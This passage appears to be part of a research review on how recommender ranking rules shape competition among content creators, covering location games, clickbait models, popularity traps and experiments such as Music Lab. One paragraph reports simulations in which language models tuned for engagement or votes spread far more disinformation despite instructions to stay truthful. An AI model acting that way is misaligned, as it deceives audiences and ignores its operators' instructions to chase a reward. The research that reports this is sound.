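Once K is much larger than L, the possible loss shrinks in proportion to 1/log K. But L is about 22,000 when ν is 0.1. For lists much shorter than that, the bound is close to 2 − ν log K, so showing more items does little to limit the loss when the recommender predicts users well. Yao and colleagues construct games that come close to the bound, so a better proof couldn't lower it much.

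The result holds not only at a Nash equilibrium but also when creators learn by trial and error, as long as in the long run they do about as well as they would have done with the best single choice. In simulations with MovieLens tastes, five creators and five recommendations, the best possible user satisfaction was about 10% higher than what users got when creators experimented at a sensible rate, and about 50% higher than what they got when creators experimented far too little or too much. With 100 creators, the gap was 2% or 3%.

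The analysis relies heavily on the assumptions that the random terms are independent and that they have no upper limit. Under these assumptions, a long enough list will contain something the user loves, however irrelevant the items are. Yao and colleagues leave open the cases of other kinds of randomness and of users who choose several items.

The other assumption is that creators are rewarded for user satisfaction rather than views. Suppose 10 enthusiasts would get a value of 1 from an item that only one creator can make, and 30 casual users get 0.02 from any general item. A second creator makes only general items. With one recommendation per user and no randomness, the specialist item brings 10 views. A general item would bring the specialist 20, because the two creators would then split all 40 users, including the enthusiasts, who get no value from general items. If creators are rewarded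 for views, the specialist therefore makes a general item, and total satisfaction is 0.6 instead of 10.6. Yao and colleagues use the same argument to show that the loss can be arbitrarily large when creators compete for exposure. Creators in the location game also compete for exposure, so the 1/log K result can't be carried over to them.

### When users can leave

The classic game also assumes that every user chooses some content, however far it is from their taste. In limited-attraction models, each creator can attract only users within a certain distance, so some users may choose nothing.

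Suppose each user on the line goes to the nearest creator but ignores any creator further away than r. If r is between 1/4 and 1/2, the only equilibrium with two creators puts them at r and 1 − r. The left-hand creator's reach then extends exactly to the left end of the line. Moving inward by d would lose it d users at that end and win only d/2 from the rival. Moving outward by d would lose it d/2 users to the rival and gain none.

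When r is 1/4, competition therefore produces the best positions, 1/4 and 3/4, without any mediator. The mismatch is r² + (1/2 − r)², which rises from 0.125 at r = 1/4 to 0.13 at r = 0.3, 0.17 at r = 0.4 and 0.25 at r = 1/2, where both creators are back at the centre. Over this range, users get better content when they are more willing to leave. If r is below 1/4, the creators can't reach everyone, and any two positions are an equilibrium if each creator reaches a full stretch of the line that doesn't overlap the other's.

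Uneven tastes weaken this protection. In the example with one big subject and many small ones, creators could still crowd into the big subject, and fans of the small ones would leave. Weiran Shen and Zihe Wang studied a limited-attraction version of Hotelling's game in 2016, and Yao and colleagues report that its worst equilibrium gives users half of the maximum welfare. Ben-Porat and colleagues cite results showing that a pure equilibrium exists in these models under several rules by which users choose at random or skip every option.

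Leaving is a realistic option for users of a feed, who can close the app. But a creator loses only if people stop watching that creator's content, and the platform may keep those users by showing them something else.

### Slow adjustment and new entrants

Even when a good equilibrium exists, creators may not find it. *User Welfare Optimization in Recommender Systems with Competing Content Creators* (Yao, Liao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with five creators and five users, one user at the centre of a plane and four around it. Users do best when each creator serves a different user, which is also the game's only pure equilibrium. In the simulation, creators start between the central user and one of the others, then repeatedly try small changes, keeping those that increase their utility. Two creators end up competing for the central user, and some of the outer users never get a creator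 of their own.

A creator in this position would gain from a large jump but not from a small step, and can't see where the neglected users are, though the platform can. Yao and colleagues therefore propose that the platform give more weight to poorly served users, either in what it recommends or in what it pays, so that small steps towards those users become profitable.

A newcomer isn't tied to an old position but faces other obstacles. *Entry Barriers in Content Markets* (Zhu, Xie and Cheung, 2025) studies creators whose only choice is quality. Under rank-order rewards, the platform awards fixed prizes according to each item's place in the ranking.

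Suppose the best item wins a prize of 1 and an item of quality q costs 2q to make. With two established creators, each picks a quality at random between 0 and 1/2 in equilibrium. An item of quality 1/4 beats the rival half of the time and costs 1/2, so it breaks even. A newcomer with the same costs must beat both creators. An item of quality 1/4 does this only a quarter of the time, so the newcomer loses 1/4 on average. No other quality makes a profit. Zhu and colleagues prove that a newcomer can't profit against any number of creators with equal costs, provided that perfect quality costs more than all the prizes together and that entry doesn't increase any of the prizes.

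This barrier lasts only while the established creators keep their old strategy. If they respond by lowering their quality, all three can break even. The barrier is also much weaker than the one in Fournier and Schröder's game, where a newcomer with no followers may get no audience from any position. Here the newcomer's items compete on equal terms, but there are too many rivals for the available money.

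Under proportional rewards, each creator is paid according to their share of total quality. A newcomer can enter profitably if their first unit of quality costs less than 1 divided by the established creators' total quality. If two established creators each have a cost of 1 per unit, they produce 1/4 each, and a newcomer can enter profitably if their cost is below 2 per unit. With ten established creators, the limit falls to about 1.11. A newcomer who is as efficient as the established creators can always enter, but one who is less efficient may be kept out.

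Easy entry doesn't always help users. When the total reward is fixed, each creator earns less as more join, and average quality can fall towards zero. Zhu and colleagues therefore suggest charging creators an entry fee and adding it to the rewards, which they prove can raise quality.

The best division of the rewards depends on which items users see. If costs rise at least in proportion to quality, splitting the rewards equally among all but the lowest-ranked creator gives the highest average quality. Under a different condition on costs, giving the whole reward to the top-ranked creator produces the best top item. *Optimal Contest Beyond Convexity* (2026) interprets these two extremes as recommendation rules: one always shows the best item, and the other picks at random from all but the worst. It measures user welfare by the expected quality of the recommended item, so under the first rule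 mediocre work lowers welfare only when it is the best available.

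## Models in which engagement differs from user benefit

In the classic location game, users go to the creator who suits them best, so creators can attract users only by serving them well. Feeds instead rank posts by engagement, which includes replies to posts that annoy people and time spent on videos they would rather turn off. Creators can therefore make users worse off even when every post is on exactly the subject its readers want.

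### Quality and tricks

Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, let each creator choose a post's quality, q, and its level of gaming tricks, g. A trick is anything that raises engagement but makes the post worse for users, such as a sensational headline or an insult that provokes people into quoting it. In the simplest version:

engagement = q + g

user's utility = α + q − g/t

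creator's cost = q + γg

Here α is the value to a user of a post made with no effort, and t is the user's tolerance for tricks. The cost of a unit of tricks, γ, is below 1, so creators can raise engagement at lower cost with tricks than with quality. Users ignore any post that gives them negative utility, and the platform shows the most engaging of the rest. A creator earns 1 when a user sees their post.

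A creator therefore uses tricks first, up to the point where the user's utility reaches zero. Beyond that point, the creator must add 1/t units of quality for each extra unit of tricks to keep the user. As a result, in equilibrium a post with more tricks never has lower quality than a post with fewer. Immorlica and colleagues prove this for users who all have the same tolerance, provided that tricks cost something. If tolerance varies, the result holds among posts aimed at the same type of user.

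Suppose there are two creators, α and t are both 1, and tricks are free. Users will accept one unit of tricks in a post with no quality, but each further unit requires a unit of quality to keep them from leaving, so a post with g tricks costs g − 1. In equilibrium, each creator picks g uniformly at random between 1 and 2. A post with g = 1.5, for example, has a quality of 0.5, costs 0.5 and beats the rival's post half of the time, so it breaks even. Every other post in that range also breaks even, and all of them give the user zero utility.

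The table compares this outcome with costlier tricks and with two other ranking rules, using the equilibrium formulas in the paper.

| Ranking rule | Cost of tricks, γ | Average quality of the post shown | User's average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 0 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Engagement | 0.1 | 0.52 | 0.003 |
| Engagement | 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Quality only | any | 0.67 | 1.67 |
| Random | any | 0 | 1 |

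When tricks are free for creators, posts have the same quality as they would if the platform ranked by quality alone, but the tricks cancel out all of the benefit to users. Under random recommendation, creators have no reason to invest in quality or tricks, so users get the baseline value of 1.

Average quality falls as tricks take more effort, because creators then put less into quality. Immorlica and colleagues conclude that platforms could improve quality by publishing their ranking metrics, which would save creators the effort of working out how to game them. In this example, that would raise quality but leave users worse off, because their average utility is γ²/3, which falls as tricks become easier.

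Everyone in the example has the same taste and gets content that matches it, so the mismatch cost is zero in every row. The loss comes entirely from the tricks, so a price of anarchy based on distance would not include it.

With more than two creators, there can be several equilibria. If there are three and tricks are free, all three may compete, or one may give up while the other two carry on as before. Users get zero benefit in both equilibria, but average quality is 0.6 in the first and 0.67 in the second.

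### When random recommendation is better

Immorlica and colleagues prove that if all users have the same tolerance and effortless content is better than no content (α > 0), engagement ranking always benefits users less than random recommendation does. If α is zero or negative, both give users zero benefit. The result therefore depends on α being positive, an assumption that seems right for a friend's holiday photos but not for investigative reporting.

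The result also depends on users being alike. A post that gives a less tolerant user zero benefit still gives a more tolerant user some. In a version of the model based on watch time, with two types of user, engagement ranking can leave users better off than random recommendation when the two types have fairly similar tolerances, and worse off when their tolerances are far apart.

When users' tolerances differ widely, engagement ranking can also lower quality. If there are N types of user and creators can realistically compete for only one type at a time, each creator stands to win about 1/N of the audience and invests accordingly. Immorlica and colleagues construct cases with free tricks in which average quality is at most 1/N, compared with 2/3 under quality ranking. With enough types, even total engagement can be lower than under quality ranking. But a platform can't simply switch to quality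 ranking, because it can't observe quality directly.

Platforms' own experiments compare feeds while creators are still writing for the engagement ranking, so their results do not contradict the theorem. The Integrity Institute's *Ranking by Engagement*, a summary by people who have worked on platforms, reports that users with engagement-ranked feeds are much more likely to keep using a platform than users with chronological ones. In the example with γ = 0.1, moving a single user to random recommendations would raise that user's average utility from 0.003 to only 0.05, while moving everyone would raise it to 1 because creators would stop using tricks.

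### Evidence from Twitter

To test whether tricks and quality rise together, Immorlica and colleagues used a survey of 1,730 Twitter users about the top ten tweets in their engagement-ranked and chronological feeds. They measured tricks by how angry the author seemed to the reader, on a scale from 0 to 4, and quality by the tweet's number of likes. The rank correlation was 0.13 in the engagement-ranked feed and 0.09 in the chronological one. For political tweets, the correlations were 0.09 and 0.14, respectively, and for other tweets they were 0.05 and almost zero.

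These correlations support the model only weakly. They are small, and likes are a form of engagement, so the same result would appear if anger attracted likes and quality played no part. Immorlica and colleagues also found positive correlations for many other emotions, including pleasant ones, which suggests that emotional tweets in general get more likes.

The Integrity Institute says that engagement is negatively related to quality, and that the most engaging posts are often clickbait, spam or scams. This conflicts with the model if quality means the effort put into a post, but is roughly consistent with it if quality means the benefit to users. In the model's example, only the posts with the fewest tricks benefit users.

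### Tricks that users can't see coming

In this model, users know how good a post is before they open it, whereas real clickbait works because they don't. In *Bandits Meet Mechanism Design to Combat Clickbait in Online Recommendation*, Kleine Buening, Saha and colleagues (2024) let each item's owner choose its click rate strategically, while its value to the user appears only after the click. A recommender that learned from clicks alone would reward misleading descriptions, so theirs also accounts for what happens afterwards.

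Users may also understand what they are getting and still fail to stop. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) gives the example of someone who wants calm music while working but stays longer when the app plays something more tempting. The algorithm benefits from longer sessions, so the user has to refuse tempting music often enough that calm music leads to longer sessions on average. If tempting music holds the user for ten songs and calm music for five, the user must refuse tempting music more than half of the time, giving up whatever enjoyment it would have brought.

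Language models show a similar trade-off when developers tune them to win audiences. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) reports simulations in which a 7.5% gain in social media engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation, even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. In simulated elections, a 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation. The simulated candidates could win votes by misrepresenting the facts as well as by changing their programmes, which was the only option for candidates in Hotelling's model.

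### Popularity traps

Kanik and Hakobyan (2024), in *Strategic Expression, Popularity Traps, and Welfare in Social Media*, study people who misrepresent their opinions to get likes. Each person holds a fixed opinion, either neutral or on one of two opposing sides, and publishes one post. People like a post only if it matches their opinion exactly. They enjoy getting likes and seeing popular posts they agree with, and dislike seeing popular posts they disagree with.

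In an example with 100 people, 10 are neutral and 45 are on each side. Each post reaches a fifth of every group, so a neutral post gets 2 likes and a post for either side gets 9. A person gains 4 for each like on their own post and 1 for each like on any post they see that matches their opinion. They lose D for each like on a post one step from their opinion, such as a partisan post seen by a neutral person, and 2D for each like on a post from the opposite side. The gains and losses based on opinion also apply to a person's own post, so they gain less from each like if the post misrepresents their opinion.

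When D is 1, a neutral person who posts honestly gets 2 likes worth 5 each, or 10 in total. Taking a side brings 9 likes worth 3 each, or 27 in total. Every neutral person therefore takes a side, and Kanik and Hakobyan assume that half choose each side.

Each neutral person gains 17 from their own post but loses 22 from what the others do, a net loss of 5. They lose the 4 they would have gained from seeing two neutral posts, worth 2 each, and another 18 because those posts become partisan, with 9 likes each. People on the two sides also lose 5 each. The two neutral posts would have reduced their payoff by 4. Instead, one post supports their side and adds 9, while the other supports the opposite side and subtracts 18, which reduces their payoff by 9.

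Kanik and Hakobyan use the term "popularity trap" for cases in which people switch opinions for likes and end up worse off than if everyone had been honest. The next table applies their formulas to other values of D.

| Cost of disagreement, D | Neutral people post | Change for a neutral person | Change for a person on either side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | one of the two sides | +8.5 | +2 |
| 0.7 | one of the two sides | +3.1 | −0.8 |
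| 1 | one of the two sides | −5 | −5 |
| 3 | their real opinion | 0 | 0 |

In this example, everyone gains when D is below 0.64 and everyone loses when it is between 0.81 and 2.89. Above 2.89, people would lose more than they gain by misrepresenting their opinions, so they stay honest. Moderately intense topics are therefore the worst, because people care enough to be hurt by disagreement but still misrepresent their opinions.

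When neutral people are the largest group, the incentive reverses. With 60 neutral people and 20 on each side, partisans post neutral content if D is below 2.33, and doing so leaves them worse off if D is above 0.16. Neutral people always gain, so the trap never harms everyone in this case.

The centre of Hotelling's line is attractive because it is close to both sides. In this model, that closeness doesn't help because partisans never like neutral posts, so posters leave the centre when few people are neutral. If people sometimes liked posts near their own opinion, the centre would be more attractive. The model also gives people no way to stop reading. When D is 1, everyone in the example would be better off if nobody posted about the topic, even honestly.

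The loss starts with misrepresentation but affects users through the positions of the posts, so a distance-based measure should capture at least part of it. Suppose each user reads the nearest post. Honest posting gives everyone a perfect match, but after the switch the 10 neutral people have no matching post. The mismatch rises from zero to a positive number, so the price of anarchy is infinite. But the price of anarchy is also infinite when D is 0.5 and everyone gains. When D is 1, it does not include the partisans' losses, because they can always find a post that matches their view.

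Kanik and Hakobyan find that personalisation can prevent the trap. If the platform shows each post to at most k people, all of whom agree with it, taking a side brings few extra likes when k is small. In the example with D = 1, neutral people stay honest when k is at most 16. Most posts on a large platform reach far fewer people than the number who share the author's opinion, so this matching would remove most of the temptation to misrepresent that opinion.

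### How the ranking rule affects effort

Even if a platform could measure quality perfectly and nobody used tricks, the ranking rule would still affect how hard creators work. *Optimal Contest Beyond Convexity* compares a rule that always shows the best item with one that picks at random from all but the worst. A creator's payoff is 1 for each time the platform shows their item to a user, minus q^β for producing an item of quality q.

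With three creators and β = 2, each creator picks a quality at random between 0 and 1 if the platform always shows the best item. An item of quality q beats both rivals with probability q², which is also its cost. If the platform instead picks at random between the top two, no item has more than a 1/2 chance of being shown, so no creator chooses a quality above 0.71, where the cost reaches 1/2. But very poor items become rarer, because an item only has to avoid coming last to have a chance of being shown.

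The paper's formulas give these averages for β = 2:

| Creators | Best item only: quality shown | Best item only: quality of all items | All but the worst: quality shown | All but the worst: quality of all items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 0.69 | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| 100 | 0.67 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Under both rules, creators compete until their costs add up, on average, to the whole reward of 1. Showing only the best item concentrates those costs in a few high-quality items. When β is above 1, each extra unit of quality costs more than the last, so spreading the same total cost more evenly produces more quality in total.

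Always showing the best item maximises the quality that users see, whatever β is. If a platform also cares about the average quality of all its items, the best rule gives the top item at least as much exposure as any other, gives the middle items equal exposure, and gives the last item none.

When β is above 1, average quality under the rule that shows only the best item can become arbitrarily worse than under the alternative as the number of creators grows. Nobody sees most of the poor items, so the low average matters more if users also search or browse, or if the feed needs many good items for each visit. Any loss comes from quality alone because the items have no positions, so a distance-based price of anarchy would be the same for both rules.

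The contest also assumes that the platform can tell good items from bad ones. In *An attention economy model of co-evolution between content quality and audience selectivity* (Chujyo, Okada and colleagues, 2026), users must do this themselves. Creators get the same payment per view regardless of quality, and users either make an effort to seek out good items or watch whatever comes. With 20 creators and users who can watch half of the items, quality collapses if a good item is worth 1 more than a bad one and the effort of being selective subtracts 10 from what a user gains. If the difference is 3 and the effort subtracts 2, there is a stable outcome in which 93% of creators make good items, although only about 4% of users are selective.

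The collapsed outcome is stable in both cases because, if almost nobody makes good items, users have no reason to look for them and creators have no reason to make them. This gives a platform more than one possible outcome, as popularity does in the location game, but here the outcomes differ in quality rather than position.

### Poor matches that help creators

A platform may also show people content they don't want in order to reward the creators who made it. *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms* (Chen, Li and Preuss, 2026) models a platform funded by advertising and creators who work harder when more people watch. The platform's best algorithm shows some viewers content that isn't worth their attention, because the extra exposure leads the creator to make better content for everyone else. The algorithm gives the least able creators no exposure and may show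 the most able creators' work to viewers who care only about other subjects.

A distance-based measure would count a cooking video in a sports fan's feed as a pure loss and leave out the improvement for people who like cooking. In this model, if the platform knows viewers' tastes and creators' abilities, it chooses the same content as a planner who cares only about viewers. Viewers are still no better off than they would be without the platform, because it shows them enough advertising to cancel the whole benefit.

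When the platform can also pay creators directly, higher advertising revenue leads it to replace some of this exposure with money. Viewers then see fewer videos on subjects that don't interest them.

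## Experiments on how audiences respond to rank and popularity

The models so far assume that users respond to an item's place in a list, its popularity, or both. The strength of that response determines whether an item with a small lead loses it or gains the whole audience. Experimenters can measure the response by changing an item's place or its displayed popularity count without changing the item itself.

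### The same songs in eight worlds

In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) tested whether the same songs would succeed if a music market started over. They built Music Lab, a website where 14,341 people, mostly American teenagers and young adults, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. A fifth of visitors saw only the names of the bands and songs. The site divided the others at random among eight "worlds" of about 700 people each, all starting with zero downloads. These visitors also saw how many times earlier visitors to their world had downloaded each song.

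In the first of the two experiments, each visitor saw the songs in a grid in random order, so a popular song had a higher download count beside it but no better position. In the second, visitors to the eight worlds saw the songs in a single column with the most downloaded at the top.

Salganik and colleagues measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all songs have the same number of downloads and close to 1 when one song has them all. They measured unpredictability as the average difference in a song's share of downloads between two worlds. For visitors who saw no download counts, they compared random halves of the group instead. The averages below come from *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market*, a 2012 re-analysis by Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues.

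| Experiment | What visitors saw | Gini coefficient | Difference in a song's share, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Random order, no counts | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 1 | Random order, counts | 0.35 | 0.8 |
| 2 | Random order, no counts | 0.20 | 0.4 |
| 2 | Most downloaded first, counts | 0.51 | 1.3 |

The average song's share is only 2.1%, so a difference of 1.3 points between worlds is large. Salganik and Watts (2009) report in *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets* that every world in the second experiment was more unequal than the most unequal world in the first. The increase in unpredictability between the two experiments is less certain (p ≈ 0.06). The visitors also differed, with 74% female in the second experiment and 36% in the first.

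Salganik and colleagues found that the best songs, judged by their success among visitors who saw no download counts, rarely did poorly, and that the worst rarely did well. No world came close to tipping, which would have given one song every download and a Gini coefficient of 0.98. But the worlds were small, with about 1,000 downloads each in the second experiment, or 21 per song.

Salganik and Watts later repeated the second experiment with 2,930 people, most of them older. Inequality was similar, but outcomes were more predictable. These visitors listened to an average of 7.2 songs, up from 3.5, and Salganik and Watts suspect the extra listening kept good songs from going unnoticed. If they are right, early luck matters most when people sample little of what is available.

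### Separating rank from visible counts

In the second experiment, popular songs had both a high download count and a better position in the list. Visitors had almost a 50% chance of listening to the most popular song, compared with 20% in the first experiment, where only the download count signaled popularity. Rank probably explains much of that gap, but the design can't show how much.

Krumme and colleagues treat each visit as two decisions, whether to try a song and whether to download it after listening. They conclude that popularity affects only the first. Part of their evidence is weak because it comes from visitors who saw no download counts. Among those visitors, the songs tried most were no more likely than others to be downloaded afterwards. Their model is more persuasive evidence, because it reproduces the inequality and unpredictability of both experiments while letting counts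 affect only the first decision.

In that model, the chance that someone tries a song depends on its place in the list and its score. The score is the song's downloads so far plus a fixed head start based on the appeal of its title. The head starts of all 48 songs add up to the equivalent of 900 downloads in the first experiment and 200 in the second. After 1,000 downloads, actual downloads therefore make up 53% of the songs' total score in the first experiment and 83% in the second.

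Krumme and colleagues also ran their model of the second experiment for 100,000 listens, 40 times as many as in each world of the actual experiment. Differences between worlds shrank to 0.8 percentage points with social influence and to 0.005 points without it. Sorting the list by popularity is part of the reason the differences persist under social influence. *On the Optimality and Predictability of Cultural Markets with Social Influence* (2015) finds that if a site orders songs by quality instead, the market becomes predictable even though visitors still respond to download counts.

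Other evidence suggests that false popularity often fades. In *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), Salganik and Watts reversed the displayed popularity of the Music Lab songs, so that the least popular appeared most popular. The false popularity became real over time for most songs, but not for the market as a whole. In van de Rijt's *Self-correcting dynamics in social influence processes* (2019), each trial included enough choices for the outcome to settle, and the better option won every time. Van de Rijt concludes that an inferior option can stay on top only if positive feedback is very strong.

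Hogg and Lerman (2014), in *Disentangling the Effects of Social Signals*, measured the effects of rank and vote counts separately. They asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to recommend science stories from a list of 100. They estimated the appeal of each story and the visibility of each list position from participants who saw the stories in random order without vote counts. They could then calculate how many votes a story should get without visible counts and compare that with the number it received.

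Stories with counts in the top quarter of the range drew about twice as many votes, relative to this expectation, as those in the bottom quarter. The same ratio was 3 for a story's appeal and 4 for its place in the list. The figure for counts is the least certain, because only 165 of about 81,000 observations fell in the top quarter. When the order was fixed, visible counts alone did not make outcomes less predictable, since the correlation between two parallel worlds was 0.90 with counts and 0.87 without them.

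The counts did change people's judgement, contrary to what Krumme and colleagues inferred for music. People recommended 75% of the stories they opened when the count was above the median and 65% when it was below. The difference in tasks may explain the disagreement, since Hogg and Lerman asked people to pick stories on important topics, whereas Music Lab's visitors were choosing songs for themselves.

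In *How many others have shared this?*, Epstein, Lin and colleagues (2022) found a smaller absolute effect on an imitation social media feed. They put random like and share counts on posts and asked 628 Americans which ones they would consider sharing. Participants shared about 5.4% of posts, and each unit on a logarithmic scale of displayed shares raised that rate by 0.7 percentage points. However, the range of counts was narrow, and by the formula that generated them, a typical post showed about 20 likes and one to four shares.

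Some people may use popularity counts mainly to break ties. *Popularity Feedback Constrains Innovation in Cultural Markets* (Gautheron, Marjieh and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 1,008 people each picked an image to edit from a set of up to 12, hoping that later participants would pick their version. When they could see how often others had picked each image, the Gini coefficient rose from 0.61 to 0.69. A statistical model of their choices suggests that following the crowd mostly replaced random choice, and that people picked on an image's own merits about as often as they did without the counts.

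### Likes and rank in a news list

*A Unified Choice Model of News Selection* (D'Ignazi, Starnini and colleagues, November 2026) compares how people respond to rank and to visible counts when choosing political news. The 370 American participants made 1,480 choices, one each on climate change, immigration, gender policies and vaccination. For each topic, they stated their own stance on a five-point scale from left to right, then clicked one of ten articles about the same event, two from each of the five stances. They saw each article's headline and a label of left, centre or right.

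In September 2026, 204 of the participants also saw numbers of likes and shares beside each article. D'Ignazi and colleagues assigned these numbers at random, independently of the articles' order.

If people had clicked at random, each article would have drawn 10% of clicks. The top-ranked article drew 17.8% and the bottom-ranked one 7.8%. The most-liked article drew 21% and the least-liked one 7.2%. Likes predicted clicks better than either rank or political stance did, but all three together predicted best.

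The estimates come from a logit model, which gives each article a score and makes its chance of a click proportional to e^score:

score = match between the user's and the article's stance + β × (10 − rank) + γ × ln(likes)

Rank represents exposure here, and likes represent a response to popularity itself. The separation isn't perfect, because some participants may have taken a high rank as a sign that an article was relevant.

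The result also does not mean that likes generally matter more than rank, because the gap between the most-liked and least-liked articles depends on the like counts the experimenters chose. These ran from a few to about 1,000, and the experimenters had stretched them to make the differences more obvious. The observed clicks imply that each step up the list raises an article's chances by about 10%. If the smallest count was 5, they also imply a γ of roughly 0.2, so doubling the likes raises the chances by about 15%. On these figures, an article at the bottom would need about 60 times as many likes to do as well as an equally good one at the top.

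The experiment also doesn't show what happens when a platform hides its like counts. The 166 people who saw no counts took part in March, six months before the others, and D'Ignazi and colleagues did not assign people to the two groups at random.

### From likes to the popularity weight

The popularity weight *a* multiplies a creator's share of the audience, whereas the logit's coefficient γ multiplies the logarithm of the number of likes. This difference matters more than the size of either coefficient. In the logit, an article's chance of a click is proportional to its likes raised to the power γ. *Popularity Signals in Trial-Offer Markets with Social Influence and Position Bias* (2015) analyses this kind of market for items in a fixed order and finds the same threshold as Germano and Sobbrio's search-engine model. Early luck has no lasting effect if the power is below 1, but helps decide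 the winner if it is above 1.

At 0.2, leads fade. If two equally good articles in equally good places have 60 and 40 likes, the leader's chance of getting the next click is only 52%. In the location game, if two creators had identical positions, the audience would shift to the leader at once, however small *a* was.

Sorting by popularity preserves part of an article's lead, because the leading article also gets the better position. If the order has settled and likes are proportional to clicks, the top article gets about 2.8 times as many clicks as an equally good one in tenth place. Without visible likes, the ratio would be 2.3. Any of the ten articles could end up at the top, so many outcomes are possible, but in none of them does one article get all the clicks.

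A rough conversion to *a* requires an estimate of how much users mind distance. D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues (2026) used similar lists in *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* and found that users at the centre clicked articles of their own stance about twice as often as chance would predict, and users at the extremes about 1.5 times as often. If an article's appeal falls steadily with distance, these rates imply that it loses between 0.9 and 2.8 points of score across the whole political line. Near an even split between two creators, a γ of 0.2 gives the leading creator a score advantage of about 0.4 times the lead. Dividing 0.4 by 2.8 and by 0.9 gives a range for *a* of 0.14 to 0.44.

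That range is below 1/2, the value above which an established creator in the location game can shut newcomers out completely. But these numbers aren't a sound basis for predicting tipping in the game, because the logit that produced them doesn't tip. D'Ignazi, Starnini and colleagues also assumed the logarithm instead of testing it against a response to audience share.

In *Of Songs and Men*, Borghesi and Bouchaud used the Music Lab results to estimate an effect that does depend on share. In their model, doubling an average song's share adds J to its appeal, measured in standard deviations of a listener's own taste for particular songs. They found J ≈ 0.17 in the first experiment and 0.30 in the second. Differences between worlds vanish as the audience grows if J is below a critical value of about 0.29, and persist if it is above. J was therefore well below the critical value when visitors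 saw only counts, and close to it when the list was also sorted. They note that other settings of the model would also fit the visitors who saw no counts, so the second experiment could be on either side of the critical value.

A click in these experiments is also a much smaller commitment than following a creator. The news readers chose one article from a list, for a fixed payment, and had no chance to learn which sources they liked. Real followers' habits could make an audience harder to win or harder to lose. Salganik and colleagues expected social influence to be far stronger in real markets, where marketing and media coverage add to it.

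Clicks alone also do not show whether readers benefit from an article's popularity. Someone might choose a much-liked article because they expect it to be good, because they want to read what others are reading, or because the large number of likes caught their eye. Fournier and Schröder's measure of welfare assumes that popularity is valuable in itself, but only the second reason clearly supports that assumption.

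### A feedback loop with real users

D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues let one person's click affect what the next person saw, unlike in the news-choice experiment. They adapted Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio's model of highlights (likes and shares) and personalisation, using five political stances and adding users at the centre.

In an initial experiment, 432 people saw lists of articles in random order. Moving up one place made an article 9% more likely to be clicked, compared with the 22% implied by the few-get-richer experiment about cats and dogs. Over nine places, a 9% effect compounds to about a twofold increase in the likelihood of a click, and a 22% effect to a sixfold increase.

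After reading, about half of the users at either extreme said they would like or share the article, compared with 30–40% of the others. This supports the original model's assumption that extreme users highlight more, but the gap is much smaller than in the simplest version of that model.

D'Ignazi and colleagues then simulated 250 users arriving one after another, with 1,000 runs for each ranking rule. They measured extremism, the average distance of clicked articles from the centre, and polarisation, the gap between what the two sides read. Giving highlights extra weight raised both measures, and so did personalisation. Personalisation alone raised polarisation more than highlights alone did, and raised extremism at least as much. Under the same rule, both measures typically varied by only about 0.1 between runs, so early luck had little effect on the overall political pattern.

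The live experiment had 1,534 participants and compared two ranking rules. The neutral rule gave everyone the same list, ordered by clicks. The other gave left, centre and right users separate lists and counted each highlight as 100 extra clicks. For each rule and each of the four topics, three lists developed independently. This made 24 lists, with about 253 choices per list. Participants saw no popularity counts, so past choices could influence them only through the order.

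The table shows the average place of each type of article, where 1 is the top of the list.

| List | Extreme left | Moderate left | Centre | Moderate right | Extreme right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral, for everyone | 6.0 | 4.7 | 2.4 | 6.7 | 7.7 |
| Personalised, left users | 4.1 | 3.3 | 3.9 | 7.6 | 8.7 |
| Personalised, centre users | 5.9 | 6.1 | 3.1 | 5.7 | 6.6 |
| Personalised, right users | 7.7 | 7.0 | 5.5 | 4.0 | 3.2 |

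Compared with the neutral rule, left- and right-leaning users clicked about 20% more on extreme articles from their own side and 15–20% less on centrist ones. Centrist users' clicks did not change significantly. Extremism rose for all four topics, though not significantly for climate change, and polarisation rose for every topic except gender policies. The simulations predicted which topics would score higher, with a correlation of 0.88 for both measures.

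The significance tests treat clicks, or blocks of clicks, as separate observations, although every click in a list depends on the earlier ones. D'Ignazi and colleagues got the same pattern with blocks of 10 to 50 clicks. A test that counted each list as one observation could not have reached significance for any single topic, because even a perfect separation of three lists from three others would arise by chance one time in 20. The agreement across topics and with the simulations is therefore more convincing than the individual p-values.

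Since the second rule changed both personalisation and the weight on highlights, the experiment can't show how much each contributed or whether they reinforce each other. The only evidence that personalisation matters more comes from the simulations. Separating the two with real users would require two more groups, one with personalisation alone and one with extra weight on highlights alone. A highlight bonus of 100 clicks is also extreme, so the experiment provides little evidence about the effect of a smaller bonus.

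Because both rules rank articles by popularity, the comparison measures the effect of changing whose actions count and how much, not the effect of popularity feedback itself. The change may even have helped users by the location game's standard, because clicks on articles that matched the user's own stance rose by 13%.

The choice of ranking rule would also change creators' incentives. Under the neutral rule, centrist articles ranked by far the highest on average, so a creator who wanted a high rank would move to the centre, as in the classic game with two creators. Under the personalised rule, moderate left articles did best among left users and extreme right articles did best among right users. The articles in this experiment had fixed positions, so it is an inference that creators would respond to these incentives.

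## Experiments in which people choose positions

In the audience experiments, people chose among a fixed set of songs or articles. Other experimenters instead fix the rule that customers or a search engine follow, and reward participants for finding a good position on a line or writing a text that ranks well.

### Two sellers

In *Theory and Experiments on Spatial Competition*, Brown-Kruse, Cronshaw and Schenk (1993) had two sellers choose positions on a line at the same time, round after round. After each round, a ball was drawn from an urn in which one ball in eight was red. A red ball ended the game, so nobody knew which round would be the last.

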